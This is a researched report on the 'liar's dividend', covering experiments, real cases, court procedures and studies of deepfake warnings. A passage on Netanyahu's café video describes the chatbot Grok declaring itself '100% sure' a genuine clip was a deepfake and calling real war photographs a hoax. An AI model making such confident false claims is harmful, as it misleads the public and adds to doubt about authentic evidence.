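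The calculation at the start of this section gives a reason to expect larger effects now, since better generators should lead viewers to think more clips are fake. But if more guilty politicians have noticed that they can call real evidence fake, each denial should be less convincing. Experiments from 2021 cannot show which change has been larger.

### How much does the fear of fakes contribute?

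Politicians were falsely saying "I never said that" long before deepfakes, and they also benefit when people doubt the evidence. In Study 3, run in October 2021, Schiff and colleagues tested whether calling a story misinformation helps a politician more than a plain denial does. They showed 2,996 people a written report of a scandal, followed by an apology, a plain denial or a claim that the story was misinformation.

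The misinformation claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the apology. The plain denial did not do significantly better than the apology. This does not show that mentioning misinformation made the difference, because the claim raised support by only 0.06 standard deviations more than the plain denial, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.15, and 0.15 would be most of what the claim gained over silence in the other experiments.

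The misinformation claim reduced belief in the scandal by 0.08 standard deviations more than the plain denial did, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People trusted the media less after either response than after an apology, by 0.12 standard deviations for the misinformation claim and 0.09 for the denial. The false claims did not lower trust compared with silence, so the most likely explanation is that an apology raises trust by confirming that the reporters were right.

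The results are easier to compare side by side. The last figure is only a rough guide because it uses leadership ratings from Germany rather than support.

| Evidence of the scandal | Claim of fakery compared with | Gain for the politician (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Silence | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Text | Apology | 0.10 |
| Text | Plain denial | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Video | Silence | 0.14 in one test, no significant gain in three |
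| Video | Apology | About 1 |

Neither team compared a deepfake claim with a plain denial of a video. That comparison matters most for the liar's dividend as Chesney and Citron described it, because they were worried about recordings. Before deepfakes, a politician could hardly say "that isn't me" about a clear video. If he can now, the claim might help him a great deal, even though it adds little when the evidence is a written report.

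One experiment suggests that falsely calling a real video a deepfake hurts its credibility no more than falsely calling it inaccurate. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023), 788 Dutch adults watched a genuine video of the European Commission's Frans Timmermans talking about climate policy. Some then read a fabricated fact-check that said the video contained inaccurate claims. Others read one that said the "climate lobby" had used AI to put words in Timmermans's mouth. Both labels made the video less credible, and the deepfake label had no larger effect. In a pretest with 108 people, the video's credibility was 4.37 out of 7 without a label, 3.84 with the inaccuracy label and 3.78 with the deepfake label.

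Participants also found the deepfake label less credible. People seem to doubt an accusation of elaborate fraud more than a complaint about accuracy. Neither label changed support for the climate policy, so here too a loss of belief in the evidence did not lead to the result the accuser would presumably want.

The experiment is only an indirect guide to politicians' denials. The accusation came from what looked like an independent fact-checker, not from someone with an obvious reason to lie, and the video showed an ordinary speech. The results are also somewhat noisy, because two groups treated identically rated the video significantly differently in the first survey. A small extra effect of the deepfake label would have been hard to detect.

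Fear of fakes might make both misinformation claims and plain denials more effective, and comparing the two would not reveal this. The viewer at the start of this section would make the same calculation whether the politician said "that's a deepfake" or "I never did that", because both responses rely on how common she already thinks fakes are. Mentioning AI would help further only if it made her think they were more common. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that plain denials may work better than they used to, but their study could not test this.

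To test whether belief in manipulation protects liars, researchers would have to vary what people believe about fakes before the politician responds. They could tell some participants that very few videos of politicians are fake and others that many are. The politician would then stay silent, simply deny the video or call it a deepfake. If denials helped the politician more among participants who thought fakes were common, that would be direct evidence of the protective effect. The viewer's calculation predicts a large difference.

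The existing data contain only hints, and they conflict. In Study 2, people who said the politician's claim had increased their support were more worried about fake news than people who said it hadn't. But among people from the opposing party, the reply that blamed opponents worked better on those who were less familiar with deepfakes, the opposite of what we would expect if learning about deepfakes makes people easier to fool in this way. However, people can be familiar with deepfakes without thinking they are common, and those who know the technology well may also know how rarely anyone uses it against a state legislator.

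### Answering a false denial

The person who exposes a scandal can answer the politician's denial, and one experiment tested whether this helps. In Study 2, some participants read a written report of a scandal, followed by the politician's claim that it was misinformation. They then read a short statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation that the politician disputed the story but there was evidence he had made the comments as reported.

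The false claim alone raised support by 0.077 standard deviations compared with silence. When the fact-check was added, support was 0.012 standard deviations lower than with silence. Schiff and colleagues conclude that a fact-check can eliminate the benefit of lying, and recommend that fact-checkers examine politicians' denials as well as the original stories.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The false claim helped the politician less in Study 2 than in the other experiments, and the benefit was only borderline significant, so the fact-check had little to remove. Participants also saw the fact-check immediately, with no reply from the politician. A real politician would reply, perhaps by accusing the fact-checkers of bias, and many voters would never read the fact-check. Fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the links about spotting fake news and deepfakes that the researchers offered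 at the end. The scandal was also written, so the study does not show what a fact-check does for a genuine video.

Dan's finding that fact-checks reduce the damage from fake scandal videos may not carry over to real ones. When a fact-check clears an innocent person, viewers have to think better of someone, but when it confirms a real scandal, they have to go back to thinking badly of a politician who has just given them a reason not to. His supporters may be reluctant to do that.

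The effect should also depend on how much people trust the fact-checker. Suppose the viewer thinks that 40% of clips are fake, so a denial has left her 43% confident that a real clip is real. If she trusts a fact-checker to be right nine times in ten, whether clips are real or fake, being told that this clip is real should raise her confidence to about 87%. If she thinks the fact-checker is right only six times in ten, her confidence should rise to only about 53%. People who doubt everything they see may therefore be the least likely to believe that any fact-checker is reliable, although they most need one.

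Liars can also exploit people's trust in fact-checks. In Hameleers and Marquart's experiment, a made-up fact-check that called a genuine video fake made the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. A fact-check first shown three days after the video did at least as much damage as one shown right after it, so someone who wants to discredit a recording does not have to respond at once.

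That partly answers a doubt about Schiff and colleagues' results. The politicians in their study replied within moments of the accusation, which the researchers suggest may have made the denials look more effective than they would be in practice. With a delay, people's first reaction to the scandal might have hardened, or the scandal might have faded from memory and left the denial as the most recent thing they had heard. The Dutch result fits the second possibility better, though it concerns a speech that few people had strong feelings about.

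### Gains that do not depend on persuading anyone

Survey experiments can detect a benefit only if it shows up in what people say about the politician. A denial can also help because other people must work to refute it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) describes how this could happen at the International Criminal Court. If prosecutors present a video of a military commander giving an unlawful order, he may say that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges reject the claim, it can delay the case, force both sides to pay for expert analysis and reduce the weight given to the recording. The commander's allies can also repeat the claim in public.

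Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford University, reports that very few deepfakes have appeared as evidence in American courts, but that parties have claimed without support that authentic evidence against them was fake. Lawyers risk more by submitting a forgery, which can end a career, than by questioning a genuine recording.

Politicians may get a similar advantage from delay. Suppose a newspaper publishes a real recording ten days before an election, the candidate calls it a deepfake, and experts need two weeks to confirm it is real. Other news organisations may wait for that confirmation before covering it, so many voters never hear the recording. An experiment that plays the clip to every participant and then measures the effect of the denial would not detect this benefit.

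## What has happened when real recordings were called AI fakes?

In experiments on false denials, a politician faces damaging evidence and calls it fake. Real disputes are more varied. Sometimes the person in the recording insists it is genuine, and much of the doubt comes from viewers who aren't accused of anything. The best-documented case of this kind comes from the 2026 war with Iran.

### Netanyahu's café video

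The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Over the next two weeks the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, visited a hospital, military bases and towns that Iranian missiles had hit. *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead* (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026) reports that journalists had little or no access to these visits and that his office supplied the footage. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumours of his death to 9 March, when people claimed that an Iranian strike had killed his brother. By 11 March people were sharing a video, with signs of AI generation, that showed a man resembling Netanyahu lying on a mound of rubble.

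On 12 March Netanyahu held his first press conference of the war, by video link. In a blurry still from it, part of his palm looked like a sixth finger. Image generators used to produce extra fingers, so some users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he must be dead. One post claiming this drew nearly five million views on X (Chopra, 2026, *What's real anymore?*). Fact-checkers quickly showed that he had five fingers on each hand. The doubters were also relying on an outdated tip, because newer generators rarely make this mistake.

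On 15 March Netanyahu posted a clip of himself ordering coffee at a café outside Jerusalem. He joked about the rumours and held up both hands so that viewers could count his fingers. Reuters verified the clip the same day, using methods that required no special software. Its reporters matched the interior to older images of the café and confirmed the date from photos and videos the café had posted.

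Many viewers called the clip AI anyway. The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) lists their reasons: the cup stayed full after a large sip, the leaf pattern in the foam stayed intact, the perspective of the shelves looked odd, and nobody could hold a hot cup for that long. When Netanyahu posted an outdoor video the next day, people noticed that his ring seemed to vanish as he moved his arm. Chowdhury's *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (2026) attributes such glitches to video compression and to a cut between two shots. Tal Hagin, an analyst who verifies online footage, told Chowdhury that people who learned they had been wrong about the six fingers moved on to the next piece of supposed evidence instead of rethinking the rest.

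The doubters then got support from AI tools and X users. Replies from Grok, the chatbot built into X, had already claimed that the press conference showed six fingers. Grok now rated itself "100% sure" that the café clip was a deepfake, partly on the grounds that a prime minister would not discuss covert operations in a public café. A later reply corrected this, stating that he had visited a real café. X users also called the genuine videos fake in Community Notes, the warnings they write for one another. One AI detector scored the café clip "96.9 percent AI-generated", while other tools classified it as real. Mediaweek's *Why Netanyahu released a proof of life video* describes posts that shared screenshots from a detector as evidence.

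### What a score of 96.9% is worth

How strongly a detector's score suggests that a clip is fake depends on how often the detector gives similar scores to genuine files, how likely the clip was to be fake before anyone tested it, and how many tools people tried before sharing a result. The 96.9% score therefore doesn't mean there was a 96.9% chance that the clip was fake.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) shows how much the number of tools matters. Ali ran three detectors on 2,000 AI-generated images and 2,000 real photographs and compared rules for combining their results.

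| Rule for calling an image AI | AI images caught | Real photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one detector flags it | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two flag it | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| All three flag it | 6.5% | 0% |

Someone who tries all three detectors and shares only the most alarming result could wrongly present about one real photograph in five as fake. A flag from only one detector is weak evidence, because 26% of the AI images were flagged by exactly one detector, and so were 19% of the real ones. A person who first thought an image had a 5% chance of being fake should raise that to only about 7% if one detector flags it and the other two don't.

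The café clip was a similar case, since one tool gave it a high score and others disagreed. However, Ali tested still images, and a score near 97% may be more informative than a simple flag. The 7% therefore shows how large the mistake could be, but it is not an estimate for this clip.

Specialists took longer than Reuters, and their findings were less clear. The detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI in the clip's sound or pictures. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed the videos, but established that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had claimed. Chowdhury's outlet, the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, sent the clip to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service through which the human rights organisation WITNESS passes disputed files to outside experts. Three teams found no significant evidence of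 AI manipulation and judged the video very likely authentic. They attributed one apparent inconsistency to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and the smooth skin and blurred background to a phone's portrait mode.

BOOM published those results on 20 March, five days after the clip appeared. By then, Netanyahu had recorded another video with the American ambassador and held an in-person news conference, where he told foreign reporters "I am alive — and you are all witnesses", according to The Forward's *‘I’m alive!’*. Deccan Herald's *'First of all, I just want to say I’m alive'* (2026) reported the next morning that the rumours were continuing.

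Nobody knows how many people doubted the café clip. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count began six days before the clip existed and would include people mocking or correcting the rumour. The case does show that a genuine recording can fail to end a rumour, even when it is verified within hours.

The case also differs from the liar's dividend, since the man in the video wanted people to believe it. Iranian state media contributed to the doubt by airing some of the rumours, and an internet blackout left many Iranians with no other source. Fakes such as the video of the body in the rubble also contributed.

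The known harm to Netanyahu himself was small, but some of the burden fell on fact-checkers. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes the researcher Alberto Fittarelli, who calls verifying everything "incredibly exhausting" and says that not everyone has the means to do it. The same doubt may do more damage when people apply it to evidence of harm to civilians. Sam Gregory, who heads WITNESS, told Chowdhury that every side in the war had used AI to make claims and had also dismissed real material as AI. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes a genuine photograph of destruction that the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets published. For hours, Grok's replies wrongly described the picture as old. They also called the news reports a hoax.

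### Leaders out of sight in Gabon and Sudan

The best-known earlier case also began with a leader's absence. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke on 24 October 2018 and received treatment abroad. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) describes how the government's lack of answers fed suspicion, until some people said he was dead. On 31 December he gave a New Year's message from Morocco, his first address since the stroke, as Mail & Guardian's *Bongo speaks for first time after stroke* (2019) reported. His movements were stilted and the setting looked staged. Many viewers, including his political rival Bruno Ben Moubamba, called it a deepfake, according to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*. A week later, soldiers tried to seize power and failed.

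There is little evidence that a false deepfake claim helped to cause the Gabon coup, though people often retell it that way. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* reports that the soldiers cited the video as part of their motivation, and Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* calls it one of the triggers. But citing the video doesn't mean they called it fake. In the statement they read on state radio, the soldiers said the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job. A viewer who thought the video was real could have reached the same conclusion, because Bongo looked unwell in it.

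The authenticity of Bongo's video also took much longer to settle than that of Netanyahu's. Internet Without Borders and Mother Jones were still looking into possible manipulation in the spring of 2019. Later forensic analysis found no alteration, though this does not prove there was none. MIT attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. The larger question of whether Bongo was alive was easier to answer, because he returned to Gabon the week after the failed coup and stayed in office until another coup in 2023.

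Both governments had kept their leader away from independent reporters and then released a video they controlled, so people had reasons for suspicion unrelated to AI. They might have found another explanation if deepfakes had not existed. Before the New Year's address, some of Bongo's critics were already saying that pictures of him showed body doubles, according to Gizmodo. Belief in deepfakes caused only the doubt that people would not otherwise have had.

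Sudan is one of the few cases with survey data. Early in the civil war that began in April 2023, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, who commands the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any footage of him was AI-generated. Others suggested a twin, a stand-in or a humanoid robot. Mohamed cites a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports. Of 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing claims that he was dead, 52.6% believed the video was real, and 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure.

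The survey found a great deal of doubt about genuine footage, but it doesn't show how much came from the AI claim and how much from the competing stories, or what the same people would have thought of the video without any rumour. Wishful thinking probably contributed, since a third of the 557 people who answered a question about their feelings said news of his death had made them happy.

### Denials by people with something to lose

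The public started the doubts about the recordings of Netanyahu, Bongo and Hemedti, or spread them willingly. Audiences seem harder to persuade when the person under scrutiny raises the doubt.

In June 2023, a recording leaked in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and others gave controversial views on the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol blamed the recording on AI, and argued in a statement on 16 July that anyone could find samples of his voice. Investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it and 1.9% accepted it. The most common objection was that AI could not yet have produced the recording, with its overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Those commenters were right about this recording, but their argument weakens as voice software improves. Comments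 on a disliked politician's post are also a poor sample of the public.

Tesla made a more cautious claim of fakery in a California court. The family of a driver who died in a 2018 crash sued the company over its driver-assistance system and wanted to question its chief executive, Elon Musk, about claims he had made about the system on stage at a 2016 conference. *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026) recounts that the recording had been on YouTube for years. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers suggested that it might be a deepfake, because Musk is famous and therefore a frequent target, without having to assert that it was one. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

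The order was a simple way to resolve the question, since Musk knew whether he had been on that stage. It also removed the advantage of being vague, because a witness who falsely denies his own words under oath risks a perjury charge. Tesla and the family settled in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury considered the deepfake suggestion.

In October 2024, shortly before an election in Mauritius, an anonymous account began posting secretly recorded phone calls involving politicians, police officers and journalists. The prime minister, Pravind Jugnauth, blamed AI manipulation. On 1 November, the communications regulator ordered internet providers to block social media until the day after the vote, which was nine days away. The authorities lifted the block within about a day, and Jugnauth's alliance then lost almost every seat. Many things influenced the vote, and nobody can say whether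 he would have done even worse without the denial. The leak also contained many separate calls, so confirming that one was real would not have authenticated the others.

At the start of September 2025, a video spread online of someone throwing a bag from an upper window of the White House. President Donald Trump's press team told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump then said the video was probably AI-generated, but this false claim had little chance of lasting because his own staff had in effect already confirmed that the video was real. He added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

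Just over a week later, viewers claimed that Trump's own video statement on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk was a deepfake, because the picture glitched. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* reports that one detector put the likelihood of AI at 0.2%, and that several experts concluded the video was not made or edited with generative AI. Ordinary editing, such as a blurred join between two takes, could explain the glitch.

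President Emmanuel Macron's remarks of October 2026 may not belong on this list. Riots broke out in France on 17 October. Four days later, in Qatar, Macron accused foreign politicians of exploiting the riots and said that AI-generated images of events that had never happened in France were circulating. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that Macron did not identify the images or explain how they had been shown to be false.

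Macron's claim has support. News organisations found apparently fabricated pictures, including one of a demonstrator in a Pink Panther costume, alongside plenty of real footage of fires and looting. He did not call any known genuine recording fake, though a critic could infer that he wanted people to doubt the real footage too. Popular AI accepts that his failure to name particular clips does not prove he was dismissing real ones. Its more modest complaint is fair. When an official names no clip, nobody can check the claim, and people can start to doubt footage he never meant.

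### Why these cases cannot show how often denial works

Most of the denials described here failed, but this list may leave out the most successful ones. It includes a case only after someone has shown that the recording was real, and a successful denial may prevent that. For example, an editor may drop the story and the owner of the original file may lose interest, leaving the recording "disputed".

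Suppose people falsely deny that 100 real recordings are genuine, and 40 of the denials succeed. Investigators later authenticate nine in ten of the recordings where the denial failed, but only one in ten of those where it succeeded. The published list would contain 54 failures and 4 successes. A reader would conclude that denial works about 7% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

The list could also mislead in the other direction. Journalists prefer dramatic stories, so they retell a false claim that people connect to a coup for years, while nobody records the hundreds of clips that a few users called fake and everyone else believed. Gizmodo includes Gabon in a list of eight real videos that people called deepfakes, and writes that such claims "helped spark a coup". Eight examples are enough to prove that the problem exists, but not to estimate how common it is, because nobody knows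 how many real videos drew no such claim.

Incident databases can make the confusion worse. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026) recorded the café clip as a suspected deepfake the day after Reuters had verified it. The entry mentions "experts" who noticed visual anomalies. A researcher who counted such entries as deepfakes would misclassify a perception effect as a direct one and overstate how common AI deception is.

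A better count needs a known denominator, such as every file people submit to a verification service in a year. WITNESS's rapid-response caseload is one example, but journalists and human rights groups send in the files they find important or hard to judge, so even a complete breakdown would not show what share of videos in general are genuine. Gregory says that human rights groups now use the service to confirm real footage in advance because they expect someone to dispute it. This would raise the number of genuine files even if the number of false denials stayed the same. Authenticating a file also does not show whether the audience kept believing the denial.

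To measure how often these denials succeed, researchers would have to record them as people make them, before anyone knows which recordings are real, and follow every one. They would note whether news outlets still ran the story, what the public believed a month later, and how many disputes remained unresolved. Without such data, the experiments on politicians' denials remain the better guide to the average effect, and the cases are more useful for showing how doubt spreads.

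### How courts handle the claim

Courts have an advantage over social media because a judge can require anyone who calls a recording fake to give a reason. It is hard to decide how strong that reason must be. If any mention of deepfakes forced the other side to fully authenticate a recording, guilty parties could impose delay and expense. But requiring proof of forgery first might deny a hearing to a defendant facing an actual deepfake, because the other side often holds the original file.

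American federal courts currently require little proof that a recording is authentic before letting a jury hear it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the recording needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from someone who was present, or who knows the speaker's voice, can be enough. The other side can still argue to the jury that the recording is fake.

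The committee that advises on these rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for claims of AI fabrication. A party alleging a fake would first have to offer evidence from which a court could find that AI had fabricated the item. If that party did so, the party relying on the item would have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. Merely suggesting that famous people attract deepfakes would not meet the first requirement.

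In 2025 the committee chose to hold this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. It moved ahead with another proposal, Rule 707, which was open for comment until February 2026. Rule 707 would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. It could affect whether a detector's score is admitted as evidence, but it would not set out how a judge should handle a claim that a video is fake. The rule cannot take effect before December 2027, so federal judges are still deciding deepfake claims under the old rules.

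*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* proposes a procedure for the International Criminal Court (ICC). It defines "synthetic doubt" as any objection, honest or opportunistic, that a digital item may be the work of AI. ICC judges have not yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind, so the paper tests its ideas on earlier cases, such as that of the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, whose 2017 arrest warrant relied on videos of alleged executions.

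The procedure has three stages:

- **The party offering the recording** explains where it came from, how investigators collected and stored it, and what else supports it. A decisive recording needs a fuller account than a background picture.
- **The party objecting** gives a concrete reason to doubt this particular item, such as a missing original, conflicting versions or an unexplained edit. It does not have to prove that the item is fake.
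- **The judges** choose a response in proportion to the doubt. They might order the other side to hand over the original file, hear an expert, give the recording less weight or, in exceptional cases, exclude it.

The second stage requires only a reason, whereas the American draft, Rule 901(c), would require evidence of fabrication. The requirement is lighter because the ICC's founding treaty forbids judges to shift the burden of proof onto the accused. Requiring any reason from a defendant could be said to shift it already, but the paper compares this to an existing rule that defendants must give notice of an alibi, which lets the court prepare and still leaves the prosecution to prove guilt. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because an alibi is a defence and synthetic doubt concerns a piece of evidence. The comparison also holds only while the requirement stays modest.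 If defendants had to hire an expert before the judges would listen, the burden would in practice have shifted to them.

The paper also proposes protections for people who lack access to the evidence. If the prosecution holds the original file, the judges should consider making it available before they reject an objection as too vague. They should normally give no weight to a missing provenance record, since most witnesses in a war zone film on ordinary phones.

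Under this test, an unexplained screenshot of a detector's score, such as the 96.9% figure, would not be enough to reopen the question of a recording's authenticity. Tesla's argument would fail too. But many people who doubted Netanyahu's café video pointed to specific details, such as the full cup, and the paper lists visible anomalies among the acceptable reasons. The test is therefore better at screening out lazy denials than bad analysis, and judges would still have to examine the cup and the café's own photographs from the same day.

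## How can people be warned about AI fakes without making them doubt what is real?

A judge can ask for a reason before treating a recording as suspect, but most people have to decide alone, often with only a general warning that AI fakes exist. People often reject more fakes after such warnings, as intended, but they may also reject more genuine material.

### How a warning can seem to work

Suppose a reader sees a mixture of true and fake news items. Before a warning, she judges 80% of the fake items and 30% of the true ones to be fake. After the warning, those figures rise to 88% and 42%. A researcher who tested her only on fake items would report that the warning worked, and would miss the larger increase in true items she judged to be fake.

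Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate truth discrimination from response bias. The theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*. It assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of fakeness, and that she calls an item fake when that impression passes her threshold. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but some true items look odd and some fakes look fine. If a warning only lowers her threshold, she will call more items of both kinds fake. Her discrimination improves only if fakes and true items come to look more different to her.

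The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of true items called fake)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who is only guessing has a d′ of 0. The measure of response bias, c, uses the same two values:

c = −½ × [z(share of fakes called fake) + z(share of true items called fake)]

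With this formula, a reader with a negative c leans towards "fake" and one with a positive c leans towards "true". Before the warning, the reader's d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. Afterwards it is 1.175 − (−0.202), or about 1.38. The table also shows her results for a feed of 1,000 items, 50 of them fake.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.37 | 1.38 |
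| Response bias (c) | −0.16 | −0.49 |
| Fakes caught, out of 50 | 40 | 44 |
| True items rejected, out of 950 | 285 | 399 |
| Total errors | 295 | 405 |

After the warning she catches 4 more fakes and rejects 114 more true items. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the extra suspicion would do more good than harm only in a feed where more than 60% of the items were fake. With 5% fakes, it does more good than harm only if missing a fake is more than 28 times as harmful as rejecting a true item. If she had instead learned to catch the same 4 extra fakes without rejecting more true items, she would have caught 88% of fakes and still rejected 30% of true items, raising her d′ to 1.70.

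### Warnings that only say fakes exist

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, measured belief in both real and fake news in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation. Its example was a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four false ones made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

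People who watched the disinformation video called more items fake than the control group did. The odds ratio was 1.16, which would raise the share of items called fake from 50% to about 54%. The increase did not differ reliably between genuine and false items. The art video had a slightly smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

| Group | Discrimination (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
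| No video | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Art video | about 0.2 | −0.19 |
| Disinformation video | 0.14 | −0.22 |

As in the worked example, a negative c means a leaning towards "fake". Some researchers, including Pfänder and Altay (2025) in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, use the opposite sign because they count calling a true item true as the correct detection. For the art group's d′, the table gives the middle of the confidence interval, which runs from 0.03 to 0.38. The article prints 0.52, but this is probably a misprint because it lies outside that interval.

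No group did much better than guessing, and neither video changed that. There is modest evidence that the disinformation video made people more suspicious. An analysis of individual answers found this effect, but the differences in c between the groups were not statistically significant. Most people who watched the disinformation video did say they felt scared and did not know "what to believe anymore".

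The video gave no advice on recognising fakes, so it is unsurprising that viewers got no better at it. Tulin and colleagues left such advice out to imitate the warnings people get from the news.

A written warning had a similar effect on judgements of video. For *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) hired an actor to play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some of the 1,396 participants watched the real recording and others watched a deepfake of it. Half of each group saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

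The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points among people who watched the deepfake and by 0.73 points among people who watched the real video. The difference was not statistically significant, so the warning did not help viewers tell the two videos apart.

In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also lowered the share who correctly said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

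Ternovski and colleagues caution that their results do not apply to every way of informing people about deepfakes. They tested the kind of alarmist message common in the press and placed it directly above the video. People who hear the same warning on the news might forget it before they watch a video a week later, but they might also hear it many times.

### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage

More helpful messages can also increase doubt. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the most common responses to misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant in the test groups saw two Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, in either a standard version or one the researchers had tried to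 improve. Participants then rated the accuracy of two false claims and three true ones on a four-point scale. The table gives the American results compared with a control group.

| What the posts contained | Belief in false claims | Doubt about true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| Fact-checks focused on the claim itself | −0.37 | not significant |
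| Tips for spotting false news | −0.14 | not significant |
| Tips for spotting biased news | not significant | +0.10 |
| Coverage of misinformation without context | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| Coverage that said misinformation is not widespread | −0.27 | +0.13 |

Fact-checks were the only posts that widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, and they did so only in the United States. In Poland, coverage without context narrowed the gap. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger.

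This table is not a reliable guide to which type of fact-check is safest. Fact-checks focused on the claim did not significantly increase doubt in the United States, but they did in Poland, where fact-checks focused on the speaker did not. This reversal could easily be due to chance, and Hoes and colleagues found almost no significant differences between the standard and improved versions. In most groups, more than a third of participants also failed a question checking whether they had taken in the posts.

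Even small increases in doubt can matter, because true claims are much more common than false ones. Suppose a reader sees 19 true claims for every false one, and her reactions match the first row of the table. Her belief falls by 0.35 points for the false claim and by a total of about 2 points across the true ones. But neither effect seems to last. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. One warning is therefore unlikely to make someone permanently cynical or to protect them permanently. Nobody knows whether repeated warnings over several years would have a lasting effect.

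### Are people too trusting or too suspicious?

How much harm a warning does depends partly on whether people already lean toward belief or doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles on how people judge news, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, rating true news as more accurate by an average of 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at judging false news to be false than true news to be true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

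People can be equally good at telling true news from false and still make different mistakes. In one of Pfänder and Altay's hypothetical examples, participants accept 50% of true items and 20% of false ones. In another, they accept 80% and 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points both times, but the first group's errors are mostly rejections of true news, while the second group mostly errs by accepting false news. Real participants were, on average, slightly more like the first group. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there may be more to gain from helping people accept true news than from making them reject more false news.

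In the meta-analysis, people were especially suspicious of news that went against their politics, but not of news that agreed with them. A general warning might therefore give readers an excuse to reject stories they already disliked, although the meta-analysis did not test this.

The conclusion also depends on which false stories researchers choose. Most studies used headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked, which may be unusually easy to recognise as false. Three papers collected headlines as news outlets published them. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and tended to believe too much.

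Several studies suggest that people also tend to accept images and video as authentic, according to *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). In *Deepfakes* (2024), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, 163 people sorted 16 videos, half of them deepfakes. They got 60% right and leaned towards "real". That leaning looks like gullibility when half the videos are fake, but it would usually be correct if only one in twenty were.

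Some researchers have therefore designed tips that build trust instead of suspicion. Tulin and colleagues describe an approach by Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) that reassures people that most news stories are reliable, especially when the headlines are informative and credible. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* also calls for trust-building tips, because the health-focused advice it tested made readers suspicious of accurate reports.

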